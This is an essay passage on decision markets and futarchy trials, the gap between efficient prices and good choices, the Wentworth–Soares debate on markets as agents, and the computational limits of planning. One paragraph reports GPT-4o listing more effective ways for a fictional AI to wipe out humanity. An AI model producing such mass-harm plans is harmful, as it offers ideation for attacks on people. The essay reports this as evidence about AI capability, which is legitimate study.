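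The proof looks sound, but it matters less to the choice than one might think. A decision maker only needs the prices to rank the options correctly when he decides, so he can do without traders' opinions about cases that his own commitment has ruled out. Suppose that the two-coin market closes at a known time and nobody will learn anything more about coin B. A trader who pushes B from 59 cents to 61 cents puts it in the lead without anybody having discovered that it always lands heads, and he has paid 61 cents for something worth 59. So no trader wants to put the worse coin in the lead. Dynomight accepts this for a bidder who knows that he is the last, but worries that everybody would then wait until the last second to bid.

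### Price, information, decision

Hanson had known about the difficulty since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. In his reply he agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices, and says the fault in each is that traders set the price before information arrives that somebody then uses to decide. Anders_H had described the same order of events when answering a reader who doubted the Kim example.

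In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson illustrates the bias with a chief executive, and simple figures show how it works. Suppose traders know that a company is in one of three equally likely conditions. In two of them it is ailing, and its shares will be worth £60 if the board fires him and £50 if it keeps him. In the third it is thriving, and they will be worth £98 if the board fires him and £100 if it keeps him. Given what the traders know, firing him would make the shares worth £6 more on average. But the board knows the company's condition, and will fire him if it is ailing and keep him if it is thriving. Traders who realise this will price the shares at £60 if he is fired and £100 if he is kept, which looks like strong support for keeping him.

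Hanson designed his own version as a worst case, and the problem seems rare to him, judging by his drawings of other correlations between the two values. The drawings show that most correlations do little harm, but we would also need to know which ones occur in real decisions. Hanson grants that there are limits to what theory can show here and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

His main remedies are to have the prices determine the decision, or to let people with the decision maker's information trade in the market. The decision maker should also announce clearly when he is about to decide. If he doesn't know when he will need to decide, he can open a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options. With the two coins, if delay doesn't reduce the payoff, waiting for the reveal is worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents. That is more than flipping either coin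 now is worth, so the organiser would do better by following the repaired market than by simply comparing the coins.

These remedies are hard for a decision maker to carry out. A board may have legal reasons not to let insiders trade, and a government that promises to ignore everything it learns after the market closes on Tuesday may break the promise if a war starts on Wednesday. Traders who expect it to break the promise will price the contracts accordingly.

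### Deciding at random, and what it costs

If a coin toss decides whether a policy goes ahead, the decision can't be evidence of anything else. Hanson suggests that a government could roll two dice before each decision and toss a coin if both show a one. Prices conditional on a toss would then show the policy's causal effect. But a toss would decide only one in 36 decisions on average, and the government would have to adopt some policies by chance.

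He proposes a version in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because he thinks this is less dangerous than randomly adopting changes. He expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but concedes that the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A reader of the post asked whether the bets would also have to stand only when the rejection was random, and I think they would. Suppose the prices favour 40 of 100 proposals. The government randomly rejects 2 of these and rejects the other 60 on their merits. Only 2 of its 62 rejections are then random, so a contract that pays out after any rejection will mostly reflect the 60 proposals rejected on their merits.

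Making bets stand only in the random cases creates a different problem, because traders then gain little by correcting a manipulated price. Suppose bets stand one time in 100, and a contractor will make £10 million if he gets the job. He can stake £100 million on holding up his own price and expect to lose at most £1 million. Somebody who bets £1 against him might win another £1, but only one time in 100, so if the stake is tied up for a year, a savings account would earn more. Hanson expects manipulators to subsidise the traders who bet against them, but here the subsidy is too small to attract anybody. An exchange could solve this by paying interest on the stakes it refunds, at some expense.

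Randomising may be necessary even if the timing is perfect. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice. For example, suppose road scheme B is worth 60 and trades at 58, while scheme A is worth 50 and trades at 20. A trader who knows this and trades last could honestly buy B and make at most 2 on each contract. He could instead sell B down to 45 and buy A up to 50. The city then builds A, the exchange cancels his sales of B at no loss to him, and he holds contracts worth 50 that cost him about 35 on average.

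This example also weakens the argument about the last bidder. Traders priced the winning scheme honestly but not the losing one, and the ranking depends on both prices. Selling B below its value would be risky if the city sometimes built the losing scheme anyway, and *Carroll Mechanisms* cites later work by Yiling Chen that does require the decision maker to randomise. If the decision maker doesn't randomise, a rejected option's price is never tested. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains, the exchange shuts down the market on a policy that the prices don't favour, because the event it was pricing can no longer occur. A single learning agent has the same problem with actions it never tries.

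According to an objection from 2026, traders can create a misleading correlation by themselves, even when neither Kim Jong-un nor late news is involved. Suppose a city is considering a lavish fountain. Welfare will be 100 if the economy does well and 60 if it does badly, with even odds, and the fountain would lower welfare by 2 in either case. If traders believe that the city approves fountains in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, they will price welfare at 90 with the fountain and 68 without it, and the city will build the fountain even though it lowers welfare.

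I doubt that this would last. A city that followed those prices would build the fountain in good times and bad, so approval would no longer be a sign of good times and the price with the fountain would drop to 78. The price without it could stay at 68, since the city would never reject the fountain and reveal that the price was wrong. But a trader could then buy the contracts for rejection until their price reached 79. The city would reject the fountain, and he would have paid between 68 and 79 for contracts worth 80 on average. The objection is stronger where nobody has enough money to move the price, or where the city decides partly on other grounds. The formal model used by the objection's supporters assumes that approval goes with good times, and the trader's profit undermines that assumption.

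### What the trials found

Hanson first posted his idea in April 1996, but he says in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations have only begun to try it in the last few years. Nearly all of them deal in cryptocurrency.

Optimism, which supports a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, ran the trial with the clearest comparison. It wanted to fund projects that would increase the value of the assets users deposit on those chains. It listed 23 candidates (22 in the final count) and asked forecasters which would grow most if given 100,000 OP, Optimism's own currency. The forecasters bet with play money, though the best could win real rewards. The five projects with the highest predictions each got a grant. Meanwhile the Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, picked its own five from the same list.

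According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters and the council chose two of the same projects. Over the 84 days to 12 June 2025, deposits in the forecasters' selection grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Nearly all of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The forecasters chose the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of those either side chose. Their top pick, Rocket Pool, which the council ranked second, finished with no deposits by Optimism's measure.

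The predictions were far too high. Forecasters expected the five projects to gain about $239 million in total, and one commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism suggests that forecasters had no reason to be careful with play money, that the starting prices may have influenced them, and that projects had an incentive to inflate their own forecasts. Such errors need not change the ranking if they affect every project equally, but the fifth and sixth projects were practically tied, so small differences in error could easily have decided which one got the last grant.

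Three projects on each side are too few to show that the forecasters chose better. A member of the council also objected that the comparison was unfair because the council had only a list of names, with no details of how the projects would use the money. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Critics raised the complaint again in feedback on the *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, saying that the exercise had turned the council into a kind of trader when its real work was judging plans. One of the critics proposed comparing the forecasters with a random selection from the list, which would at least show whether they beat chance.

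A more basic weakness is that the forecasters predicted each project's growth only with a grant, not without one. Suppose one project would gain $50 million with a grant and $49 million without it, and another would gain $10 million with a grant and nothing without it. The trial would have funded the first, although a grant would add ten times as much growth to the second. Hanson's own design avoids this problem because it compares welfare with and without the policy.

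Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that the forecasters may have found projects that were already growing. The fifth and sixth projects had almost the same predicted growth, but only the fifth got a grant, so the analysts could compare projects on either side of the cutoff, using 8,514 daily figures. The grants seemed at first to increase deposits. Once the analysts allowed for how each project had been growing beforehand, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With only five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

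MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, comes closer to Hanson's design and uses real money. It provides markets for DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members govern a shared treasury through software and a tradable token. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* describes how each proposal has a "pass" market and a "fail" market, where traders bet on whether the decision would raise or lower the price of the organisation's token. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* discusses a rule that the average price in the pass market must be 3% above the price in the fail market for a proposal to pass. Blockworks points out that this is useful only for decisions big enough to move the token's price, which excludes choices such as a mascot.

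MetaDAO's figures show how widely people use the system. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions at nine organisations. One of them, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants over four decisions, although some may have been hoping for free tokens. In October 2026 Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 organisations. Galaxy invests in digital assets, so it isn't a neutral observer, but even exact figures couldn't show whether the decisions were good. When a proposal passes, nobody sees what the token would have been worth if it had failed, and no committee decides the same proposals separately for comparison. An academic case study, *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), praises MetaDAO's voting mechanism but evaluates its design, not the results of its decisions.

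Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, examined past proposals from VitaDAO, which funds biomedical research, and found that futarchy would have led to the same decision as the members' vote every time. But they ran no markets. They estimated the value of passing and failing each proposal themselves, knowing how the vote had gone, and set the value of failing at a cautious baseline. This made agreement likely whatever real traders would have thought. Even if real markets had matched every vote, they wouldn't have chosen better than the voters did.

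A better trial would have a committee and a market judge the same proposals. Whenever they disagreed, a coin toss would decide whose verdict to follow. Comparing the average results of following the committee with those of following the market would show which had chosen better. The trial would need many disagreements, since a single project like Balancer & Beets can outweigh all the others in the average. The organisation would also have to accept the coin toss even when people felt sure the other verdict was right.

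Even a successful trial would show only that traders rank options well. Optimism's growth team drew up the list of candidates, and traders could not have funded a project that was missing from it. One of MetaDAO's busiest markets concerned a proposal to build Futard.io, a site where people could launch joke currencies governed by decision markets. Delphi Digital reports that the idea came from a suggestion by Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko. Traders could price it only after somebody had thought of it. So a decision market can fall short of instrumental efficiency even if its prices are perfect. A city that opens markets for a cable-stayed bridge and a steel truss will get no price for the engineer's arch until he persuades somebody to add it.

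## The argument that efficient prices say nothing about good actions

Yudkowsky concedes that asset markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency, because their prices don't directly select among strategic options. On Arbital, he gives the example of someone who spends a hundred million dollars to make sure that a market has plenty of trading, and wants the trading to produce a design for a thorium reactor. If this worked as well as share prices do, anyone who proposed a design they valued at M beforehand would have to accept that the market's final design would be worth at least M, or that they had overvalued their own. Nobody has worked out how to set up such a market.

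A trader who thinks a reactor company's shares are too cheap can buy them, which corrects the price. If he instead thinks of a better way to cool the reactor, he can't trade on that idea directly. He could buy the shares and send the company his drawings, but he would gain only if its engineers used them.

Hiring a company doesn't get around the problem. Yudkowsky points out that if firms were instrumentally efficient at making profits, we could get the best plant any human could imagine with a contract that paid the firm according to the plant's quality. He says standard economic theory doesn't predict this.

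### Mistakes that traders already know about

Firms also make mistakes that are already reflected in their share prices. Suppose a company's shares would be worth £100 under a competent chief executive but are worth £80 under its current one, and traders know this and expect him to stay. The price will correctly be £80, and nobody can profit from knowing that he is bad at his job, because traders already know it. If the board unexpectedly sacks him, the price jumps to £100. According to Arbital, such jumps are common, and they also occur when a firm drops another policy that many traders had long thought foolish.

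A jump doesn't prove that traders knew about the mistake. The board may have had information that they lacked, or the sacking may have convinced them that the board was finally paying attention. A known mistake can also get only so bad, because a rich investor could buy the whole company, sack the chief executive and own something worth £100 a share. But if he had to offer £92 a share to win over the shareholders and spend another £10 a share on lawyers and loans, he would lose £2 a share. A known mistake can therefore last a long time if removing it would cost more than tolerating it.

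Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* applies this reasoning to Japan's monetary policy. He had written that Japan's central bank was doing great harm by creating too little money, and a friend asked how he could claim to know better than its governors. He answered that he trusted certain economist bloggers with a good record of predictions. An imaginary cynical economist then asks why he isn't rich. Yudkowsky replies that traders also know the policy is bad, so Japanese shares are already cheap and he would gain nothing by betting against them.

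If the Bank of Japan makes a mistake, that doesn't mean anyone is passing up a payout. Only the Bank can change the supply of yen, and its governors don't get a bonus when the economy grows. In the market for large companies' shares, by contrast, thousands of traders can each correct an error without asking permission, and they make money by doing so. Yudkowsky is therefore humble about share prices but not at all humble about central banks. An outsider who can't beat a price may still be able to improve the outcome if he is allowed to.

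A price can also be wrong when nobody can profit from knowing that it is wrong. In the book's example, optimists have pushed up house prices in a town. A sceptic can refuse to buy but has no practical way to bet against a particular house, so it can remain overpriced. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable rather than efficient.

Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with his friend, the Bank of Japan got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real growth, which had been declining, immediately rose to 2.3%, and that share prices rose sharply as soon as the news got out. He admits that he picked a favourable example, and the evidence is also weaker than he suggests. A short burst of growth can have many causes, and printing money should raise share prices in yen even if companies produce nothing extra. But the argument doesn't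 depend on how well the new policy worked. It relies only on the claim that efficient share prices gave nobody a reason to think the old policy was good, and that seems right.

The old policy could last because the people who knew better, the people who had the power to change it, and the people who would have gained from a change were different people. A single agent with a single goal combines all three roles. The Bank of Japan is therefore a good counterexample to inferring good actions from efficient prices, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument from the agent's own abilities.

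### Good forecasts that don't help the decision maker

Economists have a version of this objection. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a review of research on how share prices affect companies' decisions, distinguishes two kinds of price efficiency. Forecasting price efficiency is the extent to which a price predicts the security's future value. Revelatory price efficiency is the extent to which someone can learn from the price what he needs to know to act well. If a manager already has next quarter's sales figures and traders guess them correctly, the price is an excellent forecast but he learns nothing from it. If traders know something he doesn't, such as a rival's plan to cut its prices, he might learn a lot.

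The review's clearest case comes from a model by Dow and Gorton, illustrated here with invented figures. A company has £100 million in cash and could spend it all on a factory. There is a 40% chance that the factory would be worth £200 million and a 60% chance that it would be worth nothing, so on average the company would lose £20 million by building it. Traders could find out what the factory would be worth by spending £1 million on research.

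Suppose the manager builds the factory only if the share price rises. Traders can then profit from research, because anyone who learns that the factory would succeed can buy shares before the price goes up. The company builds only in the good case, and gains £40 million on average. Now suppose instead that the manager thinks price movements are noise and never builds. The company will be worth £100 million whatever research would have shown, so nobody has a reason to do any, and the price correctly stays at £100 million. The manager is also right to ignore the price, since it reflects no research. Nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour, and the company misses an average gain of £40 million even though its shares are correctly priced.

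The problem gets worse when the decision maker does act on the price, because traders anticipate what he will do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies cases where somebody intervenes when things go badly, such as a board replacing a chief executive or a regulator helping a bank. Suppose a bank's shares would be worth between £10 and £80 without help, and the regulator wants to rescue the bank if that value is below £30. A rescue adds £20. The model assumes that traders know the exact value without help, but the regulator doesn't.

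| Condition of the bank | Value of a share without a rescue | What the regulator wants to do | Share price if traders expect him to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | £25 | Rescue it | £45 |
| Sound | £45 | Leave it alone | £45 |

The share is worth £45 whether the bank is healthy or is troubled and will be rescued, so a price of £45 is accurate. But a regulator who sees that price can't tell whether the bank needs rescuing. If he treats £45 as a sign of health and does nothing, shares in the troubled bank will be worth only £25. But a price of £25 would show him that the bank was in trouble, so he would rescue it, and traders who foresaw this would again pay £45. An article from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

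A regulator can solve this problem if he has some information of his own. Suppose his inspectors can estimate the value without a rescue to within £9, and they report £33. The true figure is between £24 and £42, which is too wide a range to decide whether to step in. The price of £45 means that the figure is either £25 or £45, and the inspectors have ruled out £45. So the regulator knows that it is £25, which neither the price nor the inspection could have shown alone. If the inspectors were accurate only to within £15, both figures would still be possible. Bond and colleagues find that a regulator with moderately good information may still misread the price and intervene too often or too seldom, and that one with poor information can't carry out the policy he wants.

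They also suggest opening a market in a contract that pays out if the regulator intervenes. Traders would price it near its full payout for the troubled bank and near zero for the sound one, so the regulator could use the two prices together to tell which bank he was looking at. This seems a sensible fix, but it works by adding a price for the action itself. A later paper, *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), identifies another reason for a government to collect its own information. The better that information is, the less the government relies on the market price, and this lower reliance makes the price more informative.

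Sometimes a trader with useful information has good reason to keep it out of the price. Suppose a company's shares trade at £100, and a trader discovers that its planned takeover of a rival will cut the price to £70. He borrows shares and sells them, at an average of £95 because his selling pushes the price down. The managers see the price fall, guess that someone has found a problem, and cancel the takeover. The shares recover to £98, and he loses £3 a share when he buys them back. A trader who expects this won't trade, and the managers will go ahead with the takeover. In their review, Bond and colleagues credit Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang with this mechanism, and note that it doesn't apply to good news, because a trader who has bought shares gains when the managers act on what he knows.

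This shows that prices can fail as guides, but not how often. Managers do learn something from them. The review cites evidence that companies sometimes call off a takeover after investors react badly to it. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2013) measured how well share prices predicted American companies' earnings from 1960 to 2014. By its measure, the share prices of S&P 500 companies became over 50% more informative about earnings three and five years ahead between 1960 and 2010, but hardly more informative about the next year's earnings.

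The companies' investment decisions also became better predictors of their earnings, so managers seem to have had more information, which increased disclosure alone wouldn't explain. Bai and colleagues can't fully rule out that firms were learning more by themselves and also telling investors more. But the gains were larger for companies where professional investors held more of the shares, which fits the view that traders' own research was responsible. Outside the S&P 500, prices seem to have become less informative, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a change in the mix of listed companies.

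So efficient prices can help a manager choose actions, but their efficiency alone doesn't make them helpful. We would also have to know whether traders have information that the manager lacks, and whether they would still profit from trading on it once he responds.

### Peppers and mushrooms

A dispute between two AI safety researchers raises the more abstract question of whether a market could count as an agent at all. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a market is inexploitable, meaning nobody can drain it of resources by trading with it, but has no utility function, meaning a single measure of value that it always tries to increase. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote up a conversation with Wentworth as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. When asked, Wentworth said it didn't importantly misrepresent him.

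Alice and Bob are the two traders in a market, and both like peppers and mushrooms. Alice ranks holdings of p peppers and m mushrooms by p²m and Bob ranks them by pm², so she cares more about peppers and he cares more about mushrooms. When the price is three peppers for a mushroom, Alice is content to hold six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob is content to hold one and a half.

Suppose that Alice owns nearly everything, with 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. Her score would go up from 288,000 to 324,000, so the market takes the trade. Suppose instead that Bob owns nearly everything, with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms. His score would go down from 12,000 to 9,000, so the market refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so somebody who knows only the price can't predict which trades the market will accept. (Soares's own figures mix up the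 two traders' holdings, and with the correct ones both would refuse the trade he describes.)

Soares doesn't think this matters much. A market can perfectly well care who ends up with the peppers, he says, and its preferences look odd only to somebody who adds up everybody's goods and ignores who owns them. Wentworth's answer is a pair of offers that cause trouble even when we keep track of the owners:

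| Offer | Alice | Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms | Alice refuses |
| B | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms | Bob refuses |
| A and B together | gains 2 peppers | no change | never happens |

The market has passed up a certain gain, but nobody can drain it. It accepts a trade only if neither trader objects, so no series of accepted trades can leave either trader worse off by their own standards. Wentworth thinks systems are commonly impossible to drain, because a system that others can drain soon has nothing left, while one that only misses opportunities can survive. He concludes that groups of agents generally don't behave like one agent.

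Soares replies that Alice and Bob would accept both offers, and then Alice would give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper ahead. If the rules forbade such side deals, capable traders would look for another way to cooperate. Suppose the market will get one of two offers, with even odds. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. He concedes that their preferences alone don't determine how they should share a gain, and that they also need some idea of what each thinks is fair.

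The pepper example is weaker than either of them says. If the price is still three peppers for a mushroom, the two mushrooms in offer A are worth six peppers to Bob. He could give Alice two peppers to make up for the one she loses, and both would be better off without offer B. They should then turn down offer B, because it pays three peppers for mushrooms worth six. The problem arises only if Alice and Bob can't trade with each other, which is an odd assumption about a market. *Why Subagents?* itself lets traders rearrange their goods in response to an outside offer. The example works much better for a committee whose members have vetoes and nothing to trade.

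Soares also replies that the argument runs in one direction. Any system sufficiently good at pursuing goals will have accurate estimates, but nobody claimed the converse. This is a fair correction, but it makes accurate estimates only modest evidence of good choices. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are very good at pursuing goals, and all 10 forecast well, as do 30 of the other 90. A system that forecasts well then has a one in four chance of being among the 10, up from one in ten.

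In an aside, he concedes that he now sees why somebody might want an argument that accurate estimates lead to good choices in systems made up of smaller ones that pursue their own goals. He had not considered that a market's choices should be consistent as well as its prices. He also admits that he has sometimes used "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for a longer list of requirements.

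### Whether the parts would make a deal

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023, he says that Soares convinced him and shows how a committee could use contracts to get around its vetoes. In the paper's example, Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree. They value the toppings as follows (both like cheese least and sausage best).

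| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they will get anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John. Both should therefore accept the agreement.

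The deal has to be adjusted if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that three times out of four they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If David gave up his veto completely, his average would drop from 2.5 to 2.25. If he instead used a random draw to give it up one time in three, his average would rise to 2.75, and John's would rise from 1.25 to 1.5. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a deal of this kind exists whenever a committee refuses to rank an option against two others that it does rank against each other. A committee that has made all such deals behaves as if it had a utility function.

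The post's argument is not presented as rigorous, and the post lists conditions that might fail. David and John must expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit both. They must also agree on how to share the gain. A reader of Soares's dialogue adds that deals get harder as the parties get further apart. A villager in medieval France would have struggled to send ten dollars to a villager in China, and the parts of one mind may have a similar problem if they can reach each other only through many intermediaries.

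The post also teases economists, most of whom deny that a real market behaves like a single agent. If they are right, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But a contract may be missing because it would cost more to arrange than it would bring in, or because it is illegal. The Bank of Japan is an example of the second. If its policy was costing the country trillions of dollars, as Yudkowsky believed, a thousandth of one trillion would have been a billion dollars, surely enough to interest the bank's governors. But paying them would have been bribery. Voters eventually got around this by electing Shinzo Abe, who had campaigned on monetary policy and put pressure on the bank, but by then the policy had been in place for years.

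Wentworth was therefore right that a system can be impossible to drain of resources and still miss gains that an outsider can identify, and he was probably right that existing markets and institutions are often like this. Soares has the stronger argument about very capable agents. If they understood that they were missing gains, and could easily make binding agreements, it is hard to see why they would keep missing them. How easily the parts of an AI system could make such agreements would depend on how it was built.

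Even a system that made every such deal might not be instrumentally efficient. David and John can agree on how to respond to any topping somebody offers them, but their agreement wouldn't lead either of them to think of asking for olives.

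## Whether good estimates lead to the best choice

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate, and whose estimates contain no error we can predict, seems to meet Yudkowsky's three premises. But it still has to have estimated the better option, forecast the results of its possible actions as well as it forecasts anything else, and have the resources to compare the options.

An agent could probably manage all of that when choosing between three bridge designs, but not when choosing among all the designs that anybody could draw, because it would have trouble even listing them.

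### Taking an umbrella

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains calibration with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. That person has only two options, and neither affects the rain. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose calibrated forecasts are 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half, and a man takes his umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. If he scores 1 for having it on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, he averages 0.8.

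He might wonder whether he should swap one action for another, for example by taking the umbrella whenever he would have left it at home. On the days with a 20% forecast, that would cut his average from 0.8 to 0.2. His swap regret is the most he could gain from any such rule, and here it is zero. Bairaktari and colleagues build on a theorem that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever their options and payoffs. So if it really rained on 40% of the days with a 20% forecast, somebody would lose by trusting the forecast. For example, a woman who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one whenever the chance of rain is above a third, but the forecast would lead her to leave it at home.

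This theorem supports the step from estimates to choices well, but it assumes an observer who knows only the forecast. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated. His customers have no swap regret, but they are right only half the time and could do better by looking outside. Epistemic efficiency relative to someone who looks outside is a stronger condition, because it requires the forecast to be right on average given everything that person can see.

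Swapping also only exchanges one listed action for another. A man can have no swap regret and never have thought of buying a raincoat.

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and the guarantee then weakens as the number of actions grows. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where ε is the calibration error, |A| is the number of actions, and L measures how sharply payoffs respond to the forecast. If L is 1 and ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.02 for ten actions and 2 for a thousand. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of 2 is uninformative. The true regret may be far lower, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

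### A list too long to write

A forecaster is given a question, such as what a steel truss would cost, but a planner deciding what to build has to think of the candidates himself. If a bridge design consists of 30 decisions, such as the span and the depth of the foundations, with ten choices for each, there are 10³⁰ possible designs. An agent that valued a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years to value them all, over 2,000 times the age of the universe. One more decision would make it take ten times as long. The number of plans that unfold over time grows in the same way, since each further step multiplies it by the number of things the agent could do next.

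Accurate estimates are little help to someone who doesn't have time to search. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1,000,000 to anyone who learns it. It is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. If someone tells us the first 20 digits of the combination, our estimate of the secret doesn't change, because every number still has a one in a thousand chance. The standard formula for the value of information therefore gives those digits a value of zero. But they reduce the number of combinations we have to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one a second, trying them all takes 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

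In some domains the list of options is short, or a planner can avoid writing it out. Noughts and crosses has only 255,168 possible games, and perfect players exist, as Arbital notes. There are far too many routes between two towns to list, but a program can find the best one without listing them all. The best route through a junction starts with the best route to that junction, so the program only has to remember one route for each junction.

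The same method works for many decisions under uncertainty. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, a computer can often find a good policy in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if every possible state of the world has been listed and the agent can see which state it is in. But the list can be impossibly long, since a world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has more states than the visible universe has atoms.

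Even with a complete list, the estimates may be poor. One commenter on Arbital thinks that when Google Maps seems to be sending us somewhere stupid, there is about a 40% chance it really is. When it is, the cause is probably something like a closed road that the map doesn't show.

### Planning in the worst case

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes how hard planning can get in a simple planning language from the Stanford Research Institute. The language describes the world by a list of conditions, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which make some conditions true and others false. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal. With three blocks on a table, there are 12 conditions (such as "A is on B" and "nothing is on C")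 and 18 possible moves.

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves all such problems without the time growing explosively with their size, although nobody has proved that no such method exists. Limiting every action to two preconditions and two effects doesn't make the problem easier. Removing all preconditions does, but few real projects have none. For example, a bridge's towers must be up before its deck can be hung.

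Part of the difficulty is that the plan may be very long. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Some puzzles need nearly that many. For example, a puzzle might start with a row of 30 switches, all off. We may flip the rightmost switch at any time, but any other switch only if the one immediately to its right is on and all those further right are off. Reaching the state where only the leftmost switch is on takes 1,073,741,823 moves, or 34 years at one move a second.

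Planning gets harder if actions sometimes fail and the planner can't see what happened. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always tell whether some plan has a better chance of success than a given threshold. Suppose an agent sends commands to a probe that can't report back, and wants a sequence of commands with more than a 90% chance of working. It can calculate the chance of success for all the short sequences, then for longer ones, and will eventually find a good enough sequence if one exists. If none exists, the agent may search forever, because no general method can always detect that. The result also applies to approximate versions of the problem.

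### Keeping up with people

These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that a superhuman agent would fail to be instrumentally efficient relative to us. Bylander accepts that rules of thumb may solve most of the problems a planner actually meets, and he cites his own finding that most instances are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise.

The results also apply to humans. Bylander points out that no intelligent creature has time for such computations. The engineer isn't finding the best of 10³⁰ bridges either, and the agent only has to do as well as he does. If he thinks of a bridge every minute for 40 hours, he will have thought of 2,400. The agent doesn't need to consider all of those, as long as it finds a bridge at least as good as the best of them.

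The agent still can't find a good design by guessing. If only one of the 10³⁰ designs is as good as the engineer's best idea, an agent that tries a trillion at random has one chance in 10¹⁸ of finding it. People find good designs because training and experience lead them to a tiny part of the list, so the agent needs a similar sense of where to look. One way it could get this is by learning how people come up with ideas.

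Suppose that one engineer in a thousand would think of a particular arch, and that the agent can imitate engineers well enough to propose it equally often. After 5,000 proposals, the chance that it has missed the arch is about 0.7%. If only one person in a billion would think of the arch, the agent needs 5 billion proposals to have the same chance of missing it. If valuing each design takes £10 of computing, the search costs £50,000 in the first case and £50 billion in the second, for a bridge that costs £400 million. Better judgement about which designs to propose would lower the cost, but being efficient relative to all of humanity would still cost much more than being efficient relative to one engineer.

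Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a small test of whether programs can produce ideas in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a Marvel film, the machine Ultron tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked the language model GPT-4o whether Ultron could have used more effective methods, and it promptly listed many. This is fair evidence that a machine can notice better options that an audience can see. The test was easy, though, because the scriptwriters needed a plan that the heroes could defeat, and GPT-4o had presumably learned from many people's complaints about the film.

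### The best program for the machine

Calculating takes time, so an agent can't always take the action with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls this ideal perfect rationality and argues that no agent can achieve it outside trivial environments. A weaker ideal asks only that the agent eventually work out what it should have done when it began to think. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. An agent could also try to choose the best calculations to make before it acts, but that choice takes time too, and may be harder than the original decision.

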